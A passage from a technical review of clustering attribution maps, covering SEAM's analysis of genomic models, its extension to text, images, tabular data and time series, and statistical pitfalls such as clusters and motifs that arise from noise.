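SEAM's usual clustering algorithm is Ward's method, a form of agglomerative clustering. At each step it merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the maps and their cluster averages. For clusters of *n*₁ and *n*₂ maps, whose averages are a distance *d* apart, the merger adds

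*n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂) · *d*².

Merging two single maps at a distance of 2 adds ½ × 4 = 2. Merging two clusters of 500 maps whose averages are 0.2 apart adds 250 × 0.04 = 10. Ward's method would therefore merge the two single maps first, although they are ten times further apart. As a result, it can separate common patterns that differ only slightly, but it may group a few unusual maps together or absorb them into a larger cluster.

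The mergers form a tree, and the user cuts it to get the final clusters. The software's default is 200 clusters, an average of 500 maps each for the usual library, but SEAM's *DeepSTARR Local Analysis Tutorial* uses 10. The user can also cut the tree at a chosen distance, which then determines the number of clusters.

Ward's method needs the distance between every pair of maps. For *N* maps there are

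*N*(*N* − 1)/2

pairs, or about 5 billion for 100,000 variants. At 8 bytes per distance they take up 40 gigabytes, whereas the maps themselves need less than one. Halving the library reduces the requirement to a quarter. The package page for SEAM warns about this memory use, and its worked examples with Ward's method on fly enhancers use 30,000 and 60,000 variants, which need about 3.6 and 14.4 gigabytes. With integrated gradients, the two examples take about 3 and 8.5 minutes on a data-centre graphics card. K-means, which the package also offers, compares each map only with the centres of the clusters and avoids the problem.

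### The Cluster Summary Matrix

Averaging the maps in a cluster gives a logo of what the model responds to in those variants. SEAM also looks at the sequences themselves, to find out which letters the members of a cluster have in common. It puts the result in a Cluster Summary Matrix, with a row for each cluster and a column for each position. (The software calls it a Mechanism Summary Matrix.)

One version of the matrix contains the Shannon entropy of the letters at each position,

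*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of each letter among the variants in the cluster. If a position has no bearing on which cluster a variant joins, its letters should appear in the same proportions as in the whole library. At 10% mutation, 90% of variants keep the reference letter and each of the other three letters appears in 3.33%. The expected entropy is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.0333 = 0.137 + 0.491 = 0.63 bits.

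Lower entropy at a position indicates that the cluster's members share a letter there. SEAM sets the threshold at 0.31 bits, half the expected entropy, which corresponds to about 4% of the variants having a mutation at that position instead of the expected 10%.

Entropy cannot distinguish a position where every variant keeps the reference letter from one where every variant has the same mutation. If the reference letter is A, the shares might be 100% A in the first case and 100% C in the second, and both give 0 bits. The second version of the matrix therefore contains the percent mismatch, the share of variants that differ from the reference, which is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. The table gives the values for a position where the reference has A.

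| What the cluster's variants have at the position | Share of A | Entropy | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All keep A | 100% | 0 bits | 0% |
| The position is irrelevant to the cluster | 90% | 0.63 bits | 10% |
| A belongs to an eight-letter site that all have lost through one or more mutations | 82% | 0.95 bits | 18% |
| All have lost A, with C, G and T equally common | 0% | 1.58 bits | 100% |
| All have the same change, from A to C | 0% | 0 bits | 100% |

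The third row assumes that any mutation in the site destroys it. Variants can then lose the site in many ways, so each position shows only a moderate rise. Some positions matter far more than this assumption implies. In a talk with the same title as the workshop paper, Seitz (2025) gives an example of a disrupted position at 1.85 bits, a value that requires more than half of the cluster's variants to have a mutation there.

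The matrix is also a partial check on the clustering. If random errors in the maps determined the clusters, every position in a large cluster would have an entropy close to 0.63 bits. When a run of neighbouring letters is intact in one cluster and often mutated in another, the clustering must depend on those letters.

The check does not work for small clusters. With 20 variants, a position falls below 0.31 bits if at most one variant has a mutation there, which happens by chance at about 39% of irrelevant positions. With 500 variants, irrelevant positions almost never fall below 0.31 bits by chance.

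### Finding the sites and measuring their interactions

The letters of a binding site tend to have low entropy together in clusters that keep the site, and high entropy together in clusters that have lost it. SEAM uses this to find the boundaries of sites without a list of known motifs. For positions *i* and *j*, it calculates the covariance of their entropies across clusters,

Cov(*i*, *j*) = Σ (*H*ₖᵢ − *H̄*ᵢ)(*H*ₖⱼ − *H̄*ⱼ) / (*n* − 1),

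where *H*ₖᵢ is the entropy of position *i* in cluster *k*, *H̄*ᵢ is its average over clusters, and *n* is the number of clusters. It then groups positions with similar covariances into sites. A site's activity in a cluster is 1 minus its average entropy divided by the background entropy. An intact site scores 1 and an irrelevant stretch scores 0. The lost site in the table would score −0.5.

Once SEAM knows which clusters have which sites, it can estimate whether two sites, A and B, reinforce each other. The formula is

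*I*(AB) = *y*(AB) − *y*(A) − *y*(B) + *y*(∅),

where each *y* is the median prediction for a cluster with only the sites in brackets, and ∅ means neither. A value of zero means that the effects add up.

| How the sites act | Neither | A only | B only | Both | *I*(AB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

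For three sites, SEAM calculates how much the interaction between A and B changes when C is also present:

*I*(ABC) = [*y*(ABC) − *y*(AC) − *y*(BC) + *y*(C)] − *I*(AB).

The part in square brackets is the two-site formula applied to clusters that all have C.

The result depends on the scale of the predictions. If each site doubles the output, the four predictions might be 1, 2, 2 and 4, which gives an interaction of 1. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, they become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction is 0.

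A complete analysis of four sites needs a cluster for each of 16 combinations, and some of these clusters may be missing. SEAM defines an ideal pattern for each combination and selects the cluster closest to it. It can therefore return an interaction value even when no cluster has the required combination, so users should check the selected clusters before relying on the value.

Seitz and colleagues acknowledge that SEAM inherits the additivity assumption of attribution maps. But the interaction formula uses predictions instead of scores, so it depends on the maps only to sort the variants. Maps of the mutated variants can also show redundancy that the reference's map does not. In the either-motif example, in silico mutagenesis gives both motifs a score of zero when both are present. With eight-letter motifs, about 25% of variants keep only the first motif and another 25% only the second,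 and their maps give the intact motif a positive score. One cluster would show the first motif, another would show the second, and the cluster with both intact would show neither.

### Separating foreground from background

In many of their maps, Seitz and colleagues noticed a diffuse pattern that stayed almost constant across the clusters of one sequence. They call this the background, and they call the motifs that appear and disappear between clusters the foreground. SEAM separates the two as follows:

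1. It halves the expected entropy to get the threshold, 0.31 bits at 10% mutation.
2. In each cluster's average map, it sets the scores to zero wherever the entropy is below the threshold, because letters that all the variants share probably belong to a motif.
3. It averages the resulting maps over all clusters to get the background.
4. It scales the background to match its strength in each cluster and subtracts it from the cluster's original average map.

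Using entropy in the second step has the advantage of also masking new motifs, because a mutation shared by the whole cluster also has an entropy of 0 bits.

An invented example shows how the subtraction affects one letter of a motif. Suppose the background is 0.2 everywhere and an intact motif adds 1. If the motif is intact in six of ten equally weighted clusters, the letter's average score is 1.2 in each of those six and 0.2 in each of the other four, where the motif is broken. The second step sets the six high scores to zero and keeps the four low ones. SEAM's source code includes those zeros in the average, so its estimate of the background is 4 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.08 instead of 0.2. Without scaling, subtracting this estimate leaves 1.12 where the motif is intact and 0.12 where it is broken. At a position outside any motif, all ten clusters contribute 0.2, so subtraction leaves nothing. Part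 of the background therefore remains in motifs that are intact in many clusters, which makes them stand out slightly more than they should. This matters little for a strong motif but could matter for a weak one.

The optional scaling factor for a cluster is

Σ |cluster's background| / Σ |overall background|,

summed over the positions that the cluster's mask leaves in. The function that computes the background has another setting that is easy to miss. It assumes a mutation rate of 1% unless the user changes it, although most of the published libraries use 10%. At 1% the threshold is only 0.05 bits, so the program masks a position only if fewer than about 0.5% of the cluster's variants have a mutation there. A motif letter that 2% of the variants have lost would then count as background, and the program would subtract part of the motif from itself.

 

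Seitz and colleagues first applied the subtraction to the promoter of the human gene PPIF, where ChromBPNet's predictions had agreed with earlier laboratory measurements of mutations. Their main model was trained on data from THP-1 cells, a human blood cell line. The data came from DNase-seq, which measures accessibility with a different cutting enzyme, DNase I. After subtraction, the motifs were sharper and closely matched three JASPAR entries. The background followed GC content, the share of Gs and Cs. Models for another blood cell line, K562, showed an additional motif for the protein KLF5, so the foreground can differ between cell types at the same promoter.

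### Mutations that switch the predicted mechanism

Seitz and colleagues used the percent mismatch to interpret a cluster of variants of a fly enhancer, with maps from DeepSTARR, a network that predicts enhancer activity. Every variant in the cluster had changed from A to C at position 121. The change turned a site for the activator AP-1 into a site for the repressor TTK, and predicted activity fell sharply. In silico mutagenesis of the reference would also have detected the drop, but its score for that C could not distinguish the loss of an activator site from the gain of a repressor site. The cluster's average map shows the new TTK motif.

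In another cluster, two mutations moved the AP-1 site three letters to the right without changing the predicted activity much. Seitz and colleagues suggest that balancing selection preserves this alternative, but predictions for mutated copies of one enhancer cannot show how selection has acted.

The most elaborate switch occurred at the promoter of the human gene PIK3R3. The model was CLIPNET, which predicts where transcription starts and in which direction, and the mutation rate was 1%. In one cluster, two mutations together created a CAAT box, a motif common in promoters. The predicted activity rose, and the predicted direction of transcription reversed. An initiator motif, which marks a starting point, also began to contribute to the prediction on the other side of the new CAAT box. That initiator was already present in the reference sequence but had not contributed to the prediction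 there.

If the library had the usual 100,000 variants, only about ten would have mutations at both positions, so the cluster alone would be weak evidence. Seitz and colleagues therefore made each mutation separately and then both together. Either mutation alone hardly changed the map or the prediction, but the pair reproduced the switch. This confirms that CLIPNET responds to the combination, though the same response has yet to be tested in cells.

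### Other libraries, including one without a model

SEAM can also cluster maps made directly from measurements. A protein-binding microarray measures how strongly a protein binds many short DNA sequences, and the data that Seitz and colleagues used cover all 65,536 possible eight-letter words. Each word has 24 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, each also measured. The logarithm of the ratio of a neighbour's score to the word's own score replaces the change a model would predict. These maps use no network, gradient or baseline, so any errors come from the experiment or the clustering.

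For the protein ZFP187, the clusters recovered the two binding patterns that the original microarray study had reported, along with weaker ones. Some of the 200 clusters contained the same motif shifted along the word or read from the other strand, because without a common reference, whole-map distances treat these versions as different patterns.

Sequence design can produce another kind of library. A standard method, in silico evolution, starts from a random sequence and repeatedly makes the single mutation that raises the model's prediction most. Each starting sequence usually leads to one solution. Seitz and colleagues devised REVO (Redirected Evolution), which finds the high-scoring stretches of that solution, prevents mutations there and starts again from the same sequence. The search must then build binding sites elsewhere. With DeepMEL2, a model of DNA accessibility in melanoma, SEAM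 sorted the results into clusters with different motifs and arrangements, many of which matched or exceeded the predicted activity of the standard solution.

### Checking the choices

Seitz and colleagues report that their findings held when they varied the main settings. They show the comparisons in supplementary figures, but the main text gives no measure of how closely the results agreed.

| What they varied | What the comparison can expose | What it can miss |
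|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | patterns that appear only at one cut of the tree | errors in the maps |
| Clustering algorithm | effects of Ward's preference for certain mergers | errors in the maps |
| Mutation rate and library size | patterns that depend on too few variants or too many mutations | mistakes the model makes at every rate |
| Attribution method | peculiarities of one formula | mistakes in the model that all the methods explain |
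| Model and type of data | peculiarities of one network or experiment | biases common to the models or experiments |

Agreement between attribution methods is most informative when the methods work differently. The PPIF scripts listed for SEAM cover saliency, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and in silico mutagenesis. The first three depend on gradients, so their agreement with in silico mutagenesis is better evidence than their agreement with each other that a pattern does not come from the gradients. *SEAM manuscript* (2025), a 4.6-gigabyte collection of the preprint's processed data and code, is a starting point for measuring this agreement.

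### Is the background biological?

Seitz and colleagues argue that the background probably reflects real properties of DNA, because it was consistent across ChromBPNet models trained on different subsets of the data and nearly identical across attribution methods. The strongest evidence is that two K562 models, one trained on DNase-seq and the other on ATAC-seq, had highly correlated backgrounds at a range of promoters, for both the total number of reads and the shape of the profile. Backgrounds also differed between species. Those in fly enhancers were often rich in A and T, whereas the one at the PPIF promoter followed GC content.

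These comparisons make some explanations unlikely. Random differences between training runs would not produce the same background repeatedly, and a preference peculiar to Tn5, the enzyme used in ATAC-seq, would not appear in a model trained on DNase-seq.

The comparison would not reveal an error common to both experiments. Both involve copying and sequencing DNA fragments, and the efficiency of those steps can depend on GC content. The two models also have the same architecture. Pampari and colleagues designed ChromBPNet to separate enzyme preferences from the rest of the signal, but that does not remove every bias the experiments share.

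Random mutation changes GC content slowly, which also makes the stability across mutation rates less surprising. Mutating 10% of the letters in a sequence with 70% GC content lowers its expected GC content to about 67%, and mutating 40% lowers it to about 59%. A model that responds to GC content would therefore give much the same background across a library made at a 10% mutation rate, whether the response reflected biology or a bias in the data.

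The correlations need a baseline, because two models that both give positive scores to G and C will have correlated backgrounds at any promoter. Correlating the backgrounds of different promoters would show how much of the agreement is specific to the sequence and how much comes from a general preference for certain letters.

Seitz and colleagues say the origin of the background is uncertain and mention DNA shape, flexibility and epigenetic features as possible sources. A direct test would change the GC content between a promoter's motifs, leave the motifs intact, and measure accessibility in cells with a method that does not share the suspected bias. Until someone does this, it is safer to publish the cluster averages both before and after subtraction, since the background may be part of how the promoter works.

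## Clustering attributions when inputs do not line up, as in text

SEAM can subtract one attribution map from another because its DNA variants all share the same positions. Sentences don't line up this way, so the fourth word of one film review has no particular relation to the fourth word of the next. TF-MoDISco handles a similar problem in DNA by sliding seqlets along one another, but this works only because a motif recurs in nearly the same letters, whereas two reviewers can give the same reason without sharing any words.

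### Three film reviews

Suppose a classifier labels the three reviews below as negative, and in each map one word scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.

| Review | Word with the score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1. The plot is dull | dull |
| 2. Tedious from the start | tedious |
| 3. I rated it two | two |

A person would probably group the first two reviews together, since both complain of boredom. In the third, the classifier relied on a rating quoted in the text, which gives away the answer without describing the film. Comparing the maps position by position would instead group reviews 1 and 3, whose maps look identical because both have 0.9 at the fourth word and 0 elsewhere.

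One remedy is to compare scores per word type. Each map becomes a list with an entry for every word in the vocabulary, and a word's score goes into its own entry wherever the word occurs. This would match review 1 with "A dull film". It doesn't help with the three reviews here, because they share no scored words and every pair gets a similarity of 0.

Another option is to rank the features of each input by importance and compare the rankings. This removes differences of scale, which is useful because, as Rychener and colleagues point out, scores from different attribution methods mean different things. But rankings are comparable only if they rank the same features. Researchers could first add up the scores within fixed categories, such as words about the plot or words about ratings, but then the clusters could not reveal a reason that cuts across those categories.

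Word embeddings let different words match. Multiplying each word's vector by its score and adding the results gives one vector per review. With invented two-number vectors of (0.9, 0.1) for "dull", (0.8, 0.2) for "tedious" and (0.1, 0.9) for "two", reviews 1 and 2 get nearly the same vector. However, this similarity comes from the embedding, not from what the classifier does with the words. If the classifier reacted to "tedious" only because one harsh reviewer used it constantly, the word's vector would still be close to that of "dull".

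The last option is to attribute the output to the network's internal features instead of to the words. Every text passes through the same network, so the hundredth feature is the same one for every review. Suppose one feature responds to complaints of boredom and another to numbers, and their attributions are (0.9, 0), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8) for the three reviews. The table compares the methods that give a similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between two lists.

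| What the comparison uses | Reviews 1 and 2 | Reviews 1 and 3 | Reviews 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Word types | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word vectors weighted by score | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Internal features | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Internal features reflect how the classifier handles the words, but they are harder to interpret because someone has to work out what each one responds to. Image researchers face the same choice. *Less is More* (2024), which looks for visual features common to a class of images, discards positions and compares the attributions given to internal neurons.

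### Horses and source tags

The practice of clustering whole maps to find out how a model behaves began with images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching his trainer's reactions. Their main example was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier that is not a neural network, tested on the 20 object classes of a standard photo collection. SpRAy analyses one class at a time:

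1. It computes a map for each image by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the model and divides it among the inputs at each step.
2. It shrinks every map to 20 by 20 cells by adding up the scores within each cell.
3. It links each map to its nearest neighbours and applies spectral clustering to the resulting network.
4. It looks for a gap in the eigenvalues to see how many clusters there are.

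Lapuschkin and colleagues also drew the clusters with t-SNE, but only to display them.

The eigenvalues come from a matrix called the graph Laplacian,

*L* = *D* − *W*,

where *W* holds the weights of the links and *D* holds each map's total weight on its diagonal. Take four maps that form two pairs, with a link of weight 1 inside each pair and none between them. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the number of zeros equals the number of separate groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a link of weight 0.1 joins one map of each pair, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the jump from 0.1 to 2 still indicates two groups. The more the groups overlap, the smaller the jump, until it no longer picks out a number. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of *L* so that they could compare classes of different sizes.

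For the horse class, the eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and the fourth. One of the four clusters had images that the classifier recognised by the horse and rider, and another had images that it recognised by hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, a line of text near the bottom of about a fifth of the horse photos. A deep network trained on the same classes showed no such split. Test scores did not reveal the difference, as average precision was 80% for the Fisher vector classifier and 82% for the deep network.

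Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by editing images. When they cut the tag out of a horse photo, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture as a horse.

This is strong evidence that the classifier used the tag, but people had already found the tag by reading individual maps. SpRAy's result on the deep network is a better argument for clustering. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that made the images square, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. The team had missed this reliance on padding when they inspected the maps by hand.

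When inputs line up only roughly, one shortcut can also split into several clusters. The tag produced two, one of portrait and one of landscape photos, probably because it occupies different cells after the photos are shrunk. A shortcut that appeared anywhere in the image would scatter further. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) compares SpRAy with a method based on internal activity, and predicts that the latter's advantage will grow when the shortcut's location varies.

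Later work tried to reduce the inspection needed. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scores how well the clusters of each class separate, so that people can start with the most suspicious classes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used SpRAy to label which images contained a shortcut, because many methods for correcting a model need such labels. SpRAy worked well on handwritten zeros, half of them red, giving one cluster for colour and one for shape. It worked less well when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. Delzer and Bender note that maps of deeper layers can give better clusters, especially when two features overlap in the image.

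### Clustering rankings

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, worked with tables of data, where every input has the same named features. Their method, GAM, takes the absolute value of each score and divides it by the map's total, so only relative importance remains. It then measures how much two rankings disagree. One of their two distances, a weighted form of Kendall's tau, is

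Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ, summed over the pairs of features *i* and *j* that the two maps rank in opposite order,

where *w*ᵢ is the product of feature *i*'s importance in the first map and its importance in the second. The other distance, based on Spearman's rho, adds up *w*ᵢ times the squared difference in rank, and is faster to compute.

These weights can make the Kendall distance much larger between two nearly identical maps than between two opposite ones. If one map gives two features 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both weights are 0.09 and the distance is about 0.008. For maps of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), which barely differ, the distance is about 0.062. The formula would also fail on raw text, because a word missing from one text has a weight of 0. Two reviews with no scored word in common would therefore have a distance of 0, as if their maps were identical.

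GAM clusters the rankings with *k*-medoids, which represents each cluster by whichever of its maps has the smallest total distance to the others. Ibrahim and colleagues tested it on artificial data in which only feature A predicted the class for some inputs and only feature B for the rest. The maps came from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around each input. With 2,000 test inputs split evenly, GAM found a group of 953 whose central map gave 93% of the importance to A, and a group of 1,047 whose central map gave 95% to B. When A predicted the class for 75% of the inputs, the A group contained 72% of the inputs.

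The attribution method mattered a good deal. With integrated gradients and a baseline chosen to give a neutral prediction, the A group had only 610 of the 2,000 inputs, although it should have had at least half in both experiments. In a user study with credit data, 94% of the responses correctly identified the three features that were pure noise. This shows that people can read the summaries, but not that the groups are real. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) later clustered SHAP scores, which approximate Shapley values, in a simulation and also recovered two subgroups that had been built into one class.

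### Removing noise or finding subgroups

SpRAy and GAM are used to find subgroups of behaviour, whereas TF-MoDISco uses clusters mainly to obtain clean averages. SEAM does both. When the goal is to remove noise, differences between maps in a cluster are treated as errors and averaged out. The natural check is to retrain the model or use new inputs and see whether the averages stay the same.

When the goal is to find subgroups, the differences between maps are the finding, so a stable average is not enough evidence. Random errors can also produce clusters, and any clustering program will divide a uniform cloud of points if the user asks for two groups. A useful check is to change the feature that supposedly defines a group and see whether the predictions change for that group but not for the others, using random groups of the same size as a comparison.

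The two aims also require different treatment of small clusters. TF-MoDISco disbands its smallest clusters, which is sensible when they are mostly noise. But an auditor may be looking for a shortcut that affects only 20 inputs out of 10,000.

### Time series

Sensor readings have positions, but the same event can start later or last longer in one recording than in another. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) explains that dynamic time warping handles this by stretching parts of two series to find the alignment with the smallest total distance. For example, the series 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0 have a point-by-point Euclidean distance of about 3.2. Dynamic time warping lets one point match several, so the two series align perfectly and their distance is 0.

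Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations*, tested whether saliency maps help to recover subgroups. In each of three datasets, with 8, 11 and 8 classes, they merged alternate classes into two large ones and trained a network to tell the two apart. The networks classified 87 to 97% of test signals correctly. The team then clustered the signals in each predicted class, using dynamic time warping on the signals, the maps, or both. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the clusters match the original classes perfectly and around 0 if they match no better than chance.

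| Dataset and merged class | Signals only | Maps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures, first | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Hand gestures, second | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Insect wingbeats, first | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Insect wingbeats, second | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Simulated signals, first | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Simulated signals, second | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Adding the maps to the signals helped in five of the six cases and made no difference in the other. The maps alone did worse than the signals in two cases, since a map shows when something important happened but not what. Part of the gain may come from getting the number of clusters right. For the second gesture class and the second simulated class, the automatic rule gave three clusters with the signals alone but the correct four with the maps added.

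Bohne and colleagues also had a language model match each cluster's average signal to written descriptions of the classes. It identified 10 of the 27 classes with the maps and 7 without them. Both tests measure agreement with classes that people defined. If a network used the same part of the signal for two gestures, a faithful map would not separate them, and its score would be too low.

Other recent work on time series is closer to motif discovery. *INSHAPE* (2026) groups important segments of varying length into patterns for the whole dataset, much as TF-MoDISco does with seqlets. *L2GTX* (2026) merges similar clusters from the explanations of individual series, then summarizes each class using a few representative series.

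### Language models

Hardly any work from 2025 or 2026 seems to cluster attribution maps over the words of a text. Researchers look for shortcuts in individual maps instead. *DBR* (2025), for example, computes integrated gradients for each text and treats the highest-scoring tokens as shortcuts. A person cannot tell from a high score alone whether a token is a shortcut or a good reason for the prediction, but a cluster of similar cases would at least show them what the cases have in common.

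The closest work on language models compares their internal parts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) clusters passages by the internal state of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to discover behaviours nobody had specified. *ADAG* (2026) groups internal features with similar attribution profiles instead of grouping texts. On a set of questions about capitals, it sorted the features into 64 groups and automatically wrote a description of each.

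In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) clustered 780,000 tokens in context, using an even smaller model, Pythia-14M. For each token, they estimated how each attention head's behaviour varies with the model's error on that token when the parameters shift slightly. This method is related to attribution but does not score the input words. They found 510 clusters, including one for opening brackets in multiple-choice answers. Asterisks used for multiplication and for emphasis fell into different clusters, a distinction they would have missed by comparing word types. Half of the clusters matched a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate method for breaking a network's activity into interpretable parts.

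*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) comes closest to clustering attribution maps. It studies circuits, small sets of internal connections that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging each connection's attribution over many examples. Rai and colleagues measure how well a circuit works with a score that is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every connection disabled.

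They first showed that averaging can hide separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on that task but 0.12 on addition. A single circuit derived from an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, so its scores did not reveal that it contained two mechanisms.

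Their remedy, DCD-Cluster, groups the examples before averaging. For each example it keeps the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total attribution, and records only which connections are in the set. It compresses this list to 20 numbers, clusters the examples with *k*-means, and derives a circuit from each cluster. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2, it found seven clusters, each with examples from only one task. That is a fairly easy test, because the text of the two tasks also looks very different.

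Variants of a single task were harder to separate. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In seven pairs, neither variant's circuit worked for the other, which is their best evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for the two variants. In these pairs, between 87% and 100% of the examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. They had to set the number of clusters themselves because the automatic rule produced too many. Circuits from the clusters split clearly by variant in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth, while circuits from random groups split by variant in two pairs. In the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups.

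## Choosing the number of clusters and reading their averages

The average of a cluster nearly always looks cleaner than its members, even if the cluster arose by chance. How far to trust the average depends on how the maps' errors are correlated and whether those errors helped form the cluster. Both also affect how many clusters to keep.

### What averaging removes

Take one letter at one position in a cluster of *n* maps. Its score in map *i* is

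score*ᵢ* = *c* + *b* + *e*ᵢ,

where *c* is the letter's true contribution to the model's output, *b* is an error that all the maps share, and *e*ᵢ is a random error that differs from map to map. For now, *c* is the same in every map of the cluster. The average score is then *c* + *b* plus the average of the random errors, so averaging leaves *b* as it was. If a badly chosen baseline adds 0.3 to the letter's score in every map, it also adds 0.3 to the average of a million maps.

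Suppose the random errors have standard deviation *s*, and any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum consists of *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

The same expression applies to averaging the maps of retrained networks, where *r* is the correlation between one network's errors on different sequences. The table gives the standard deviation that remains when *s* = 1.

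| Maps in the cluster | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

If the noise in different maps has a correlation of 0.2, averaging a hundred maps reduces it about as much as averaging five independent ones, and adding thousands more hardly helps. Some correlation is likely in a mutagenesis library because two variants made at a 10% mutation rate have the same letter at about 81% of positions, and the same network computes both maps.

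The usual error bars do not show this problem, because they are calculated from the differences between maps, and an error common to all the maps shifts them together. In the example with 100 maps and *r* = 0.2, the scores within the cluster have a standard deviation of about 0.89. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 0.09, about a fifth of the true value of 0.46.

### Clusters made of noise

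The formula assumes that the errors do not affect which cluster each map goes into. In practice they do, because a clustering algorithm compares scores that include these errors.

If we draw 10,000 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then split them into two clusters at zero, the positive numbers average √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the negative ones about −0.80. Drawing more numbers only brings the averages closer to ±0.80. In an ordinary *t*-test, the two averages would be more than 130 standard errors apart, even though all the numbers came from one distribution.

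The same thing happens with whole images. In *Confirmation Bias in Gaussian Mixture Models*, Balanov, Bendory and Huleihel (2024) assigned each of two million images of pure noise to whichever of 12 portraits of mathematicians it matched best, then averaged the images in each group. Each average resembled its group's portrait. Their theory gives the same 0.80 when there are two templates and one is the negative of the other. For a large number *L* of nearly unrelated templates, the strength of the false pattern grows roughly as √(2 ln *L*), because each noise image has more templates to match by chance. Calculated without this approximation, the strength is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 unrelated templates and 2.7 for 200.

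When attribution maps are clustered, the centre of each cluster has much the same effect as a portrait supplied in advance, once the algorithm assigns maps to it. The false pattern is more visible when it covers fewer scores, so the danger is greatest with short maps. A pattern of 2.7 standard deviations spread evenly over the 996 scores of a fly enhancer adds only 0.09 standard deviations to each, which a reader would hardly notice in a logo. If the same pattern is concentrated on four letters, it adds about 1.4 to each and looks like a motif.

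TF-MoDISco selects and aligns short windows called seqlets, and these steps can also turn noise into a pattern. By default, the program keeps at least the 3% of windows whose summed scores are largest in absolute value. If all the sums were pure Gaussian noise, the positive ones in that 3% would average 2.5 standard deviations above zero. Spread over a 20-letter window, that excess would raise each letter's average score by more than half the standard deviation of a single score. The result would be a raised plateau without any particular motif.

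The alignment step can then add a shape to the average, because it places each seqlet where it best matches the average so far. If a 20-letter seqlet can move up to six letters either way and lie on either strand, it has 26 possible placements, and the best of 26 unrelated random matches is about two standard deviations better than a typical one. *Einstein from Noise* (2024) analyses a well-known demonstration of this effect, in which researchers shift images of pure noise to match a picture of Einstein, average them, and get an image that looks like the picture. According to Balanov and colleagues, the effect was central to a dispute over the structure of an HIV molecule. *Structure from Noise* (2025) extends the analysis to programs that pick the best-matching patches from a noisy image and then average them by class, much like cutting out and clustering seqlets.

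One check is to run the whole procedure on data without the structure it is meant to find. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes ClusterDE, a method for gene-expression data that generates synthetic data with only one cluster, repeats the entire analysis on it, and uses the false discoveries to calibrate those from the real data. A similar check for seqlets is to compute maps of shuffled sequences and count the motifs TF-MoDISco reports. Shuffled sequences contain some real motifs by chance, so this count tends to overestimate how many false motifs the procedure reports.

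### Clustering one set of maps and averaging another

A more direct remedy is to average scores whose errors did not help to form the clusters:

1. Train a second network on the same data from different starting weights.
2. Compute maps of the same sequences with both networks.
3. Cluster the first network's maps.
4. Keep those groups of sequences, but average the second network's maps within them.

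If the 10,000 random numbers were the first network's errors, and the second network's errors were independent of them, the new averages would typically lie within 0.014 of zero, while a real difference between the groups would remain. If the two networks make similar errors, the false averages shrink but don't disappear. With a correlation of 0.3 between the networks' errors, they would be 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24 instead of 0.80. Recomputing the maps with new shuffled baselines takes less computation than retraining, but it leaves all of the network's own errors in both sets of maps.

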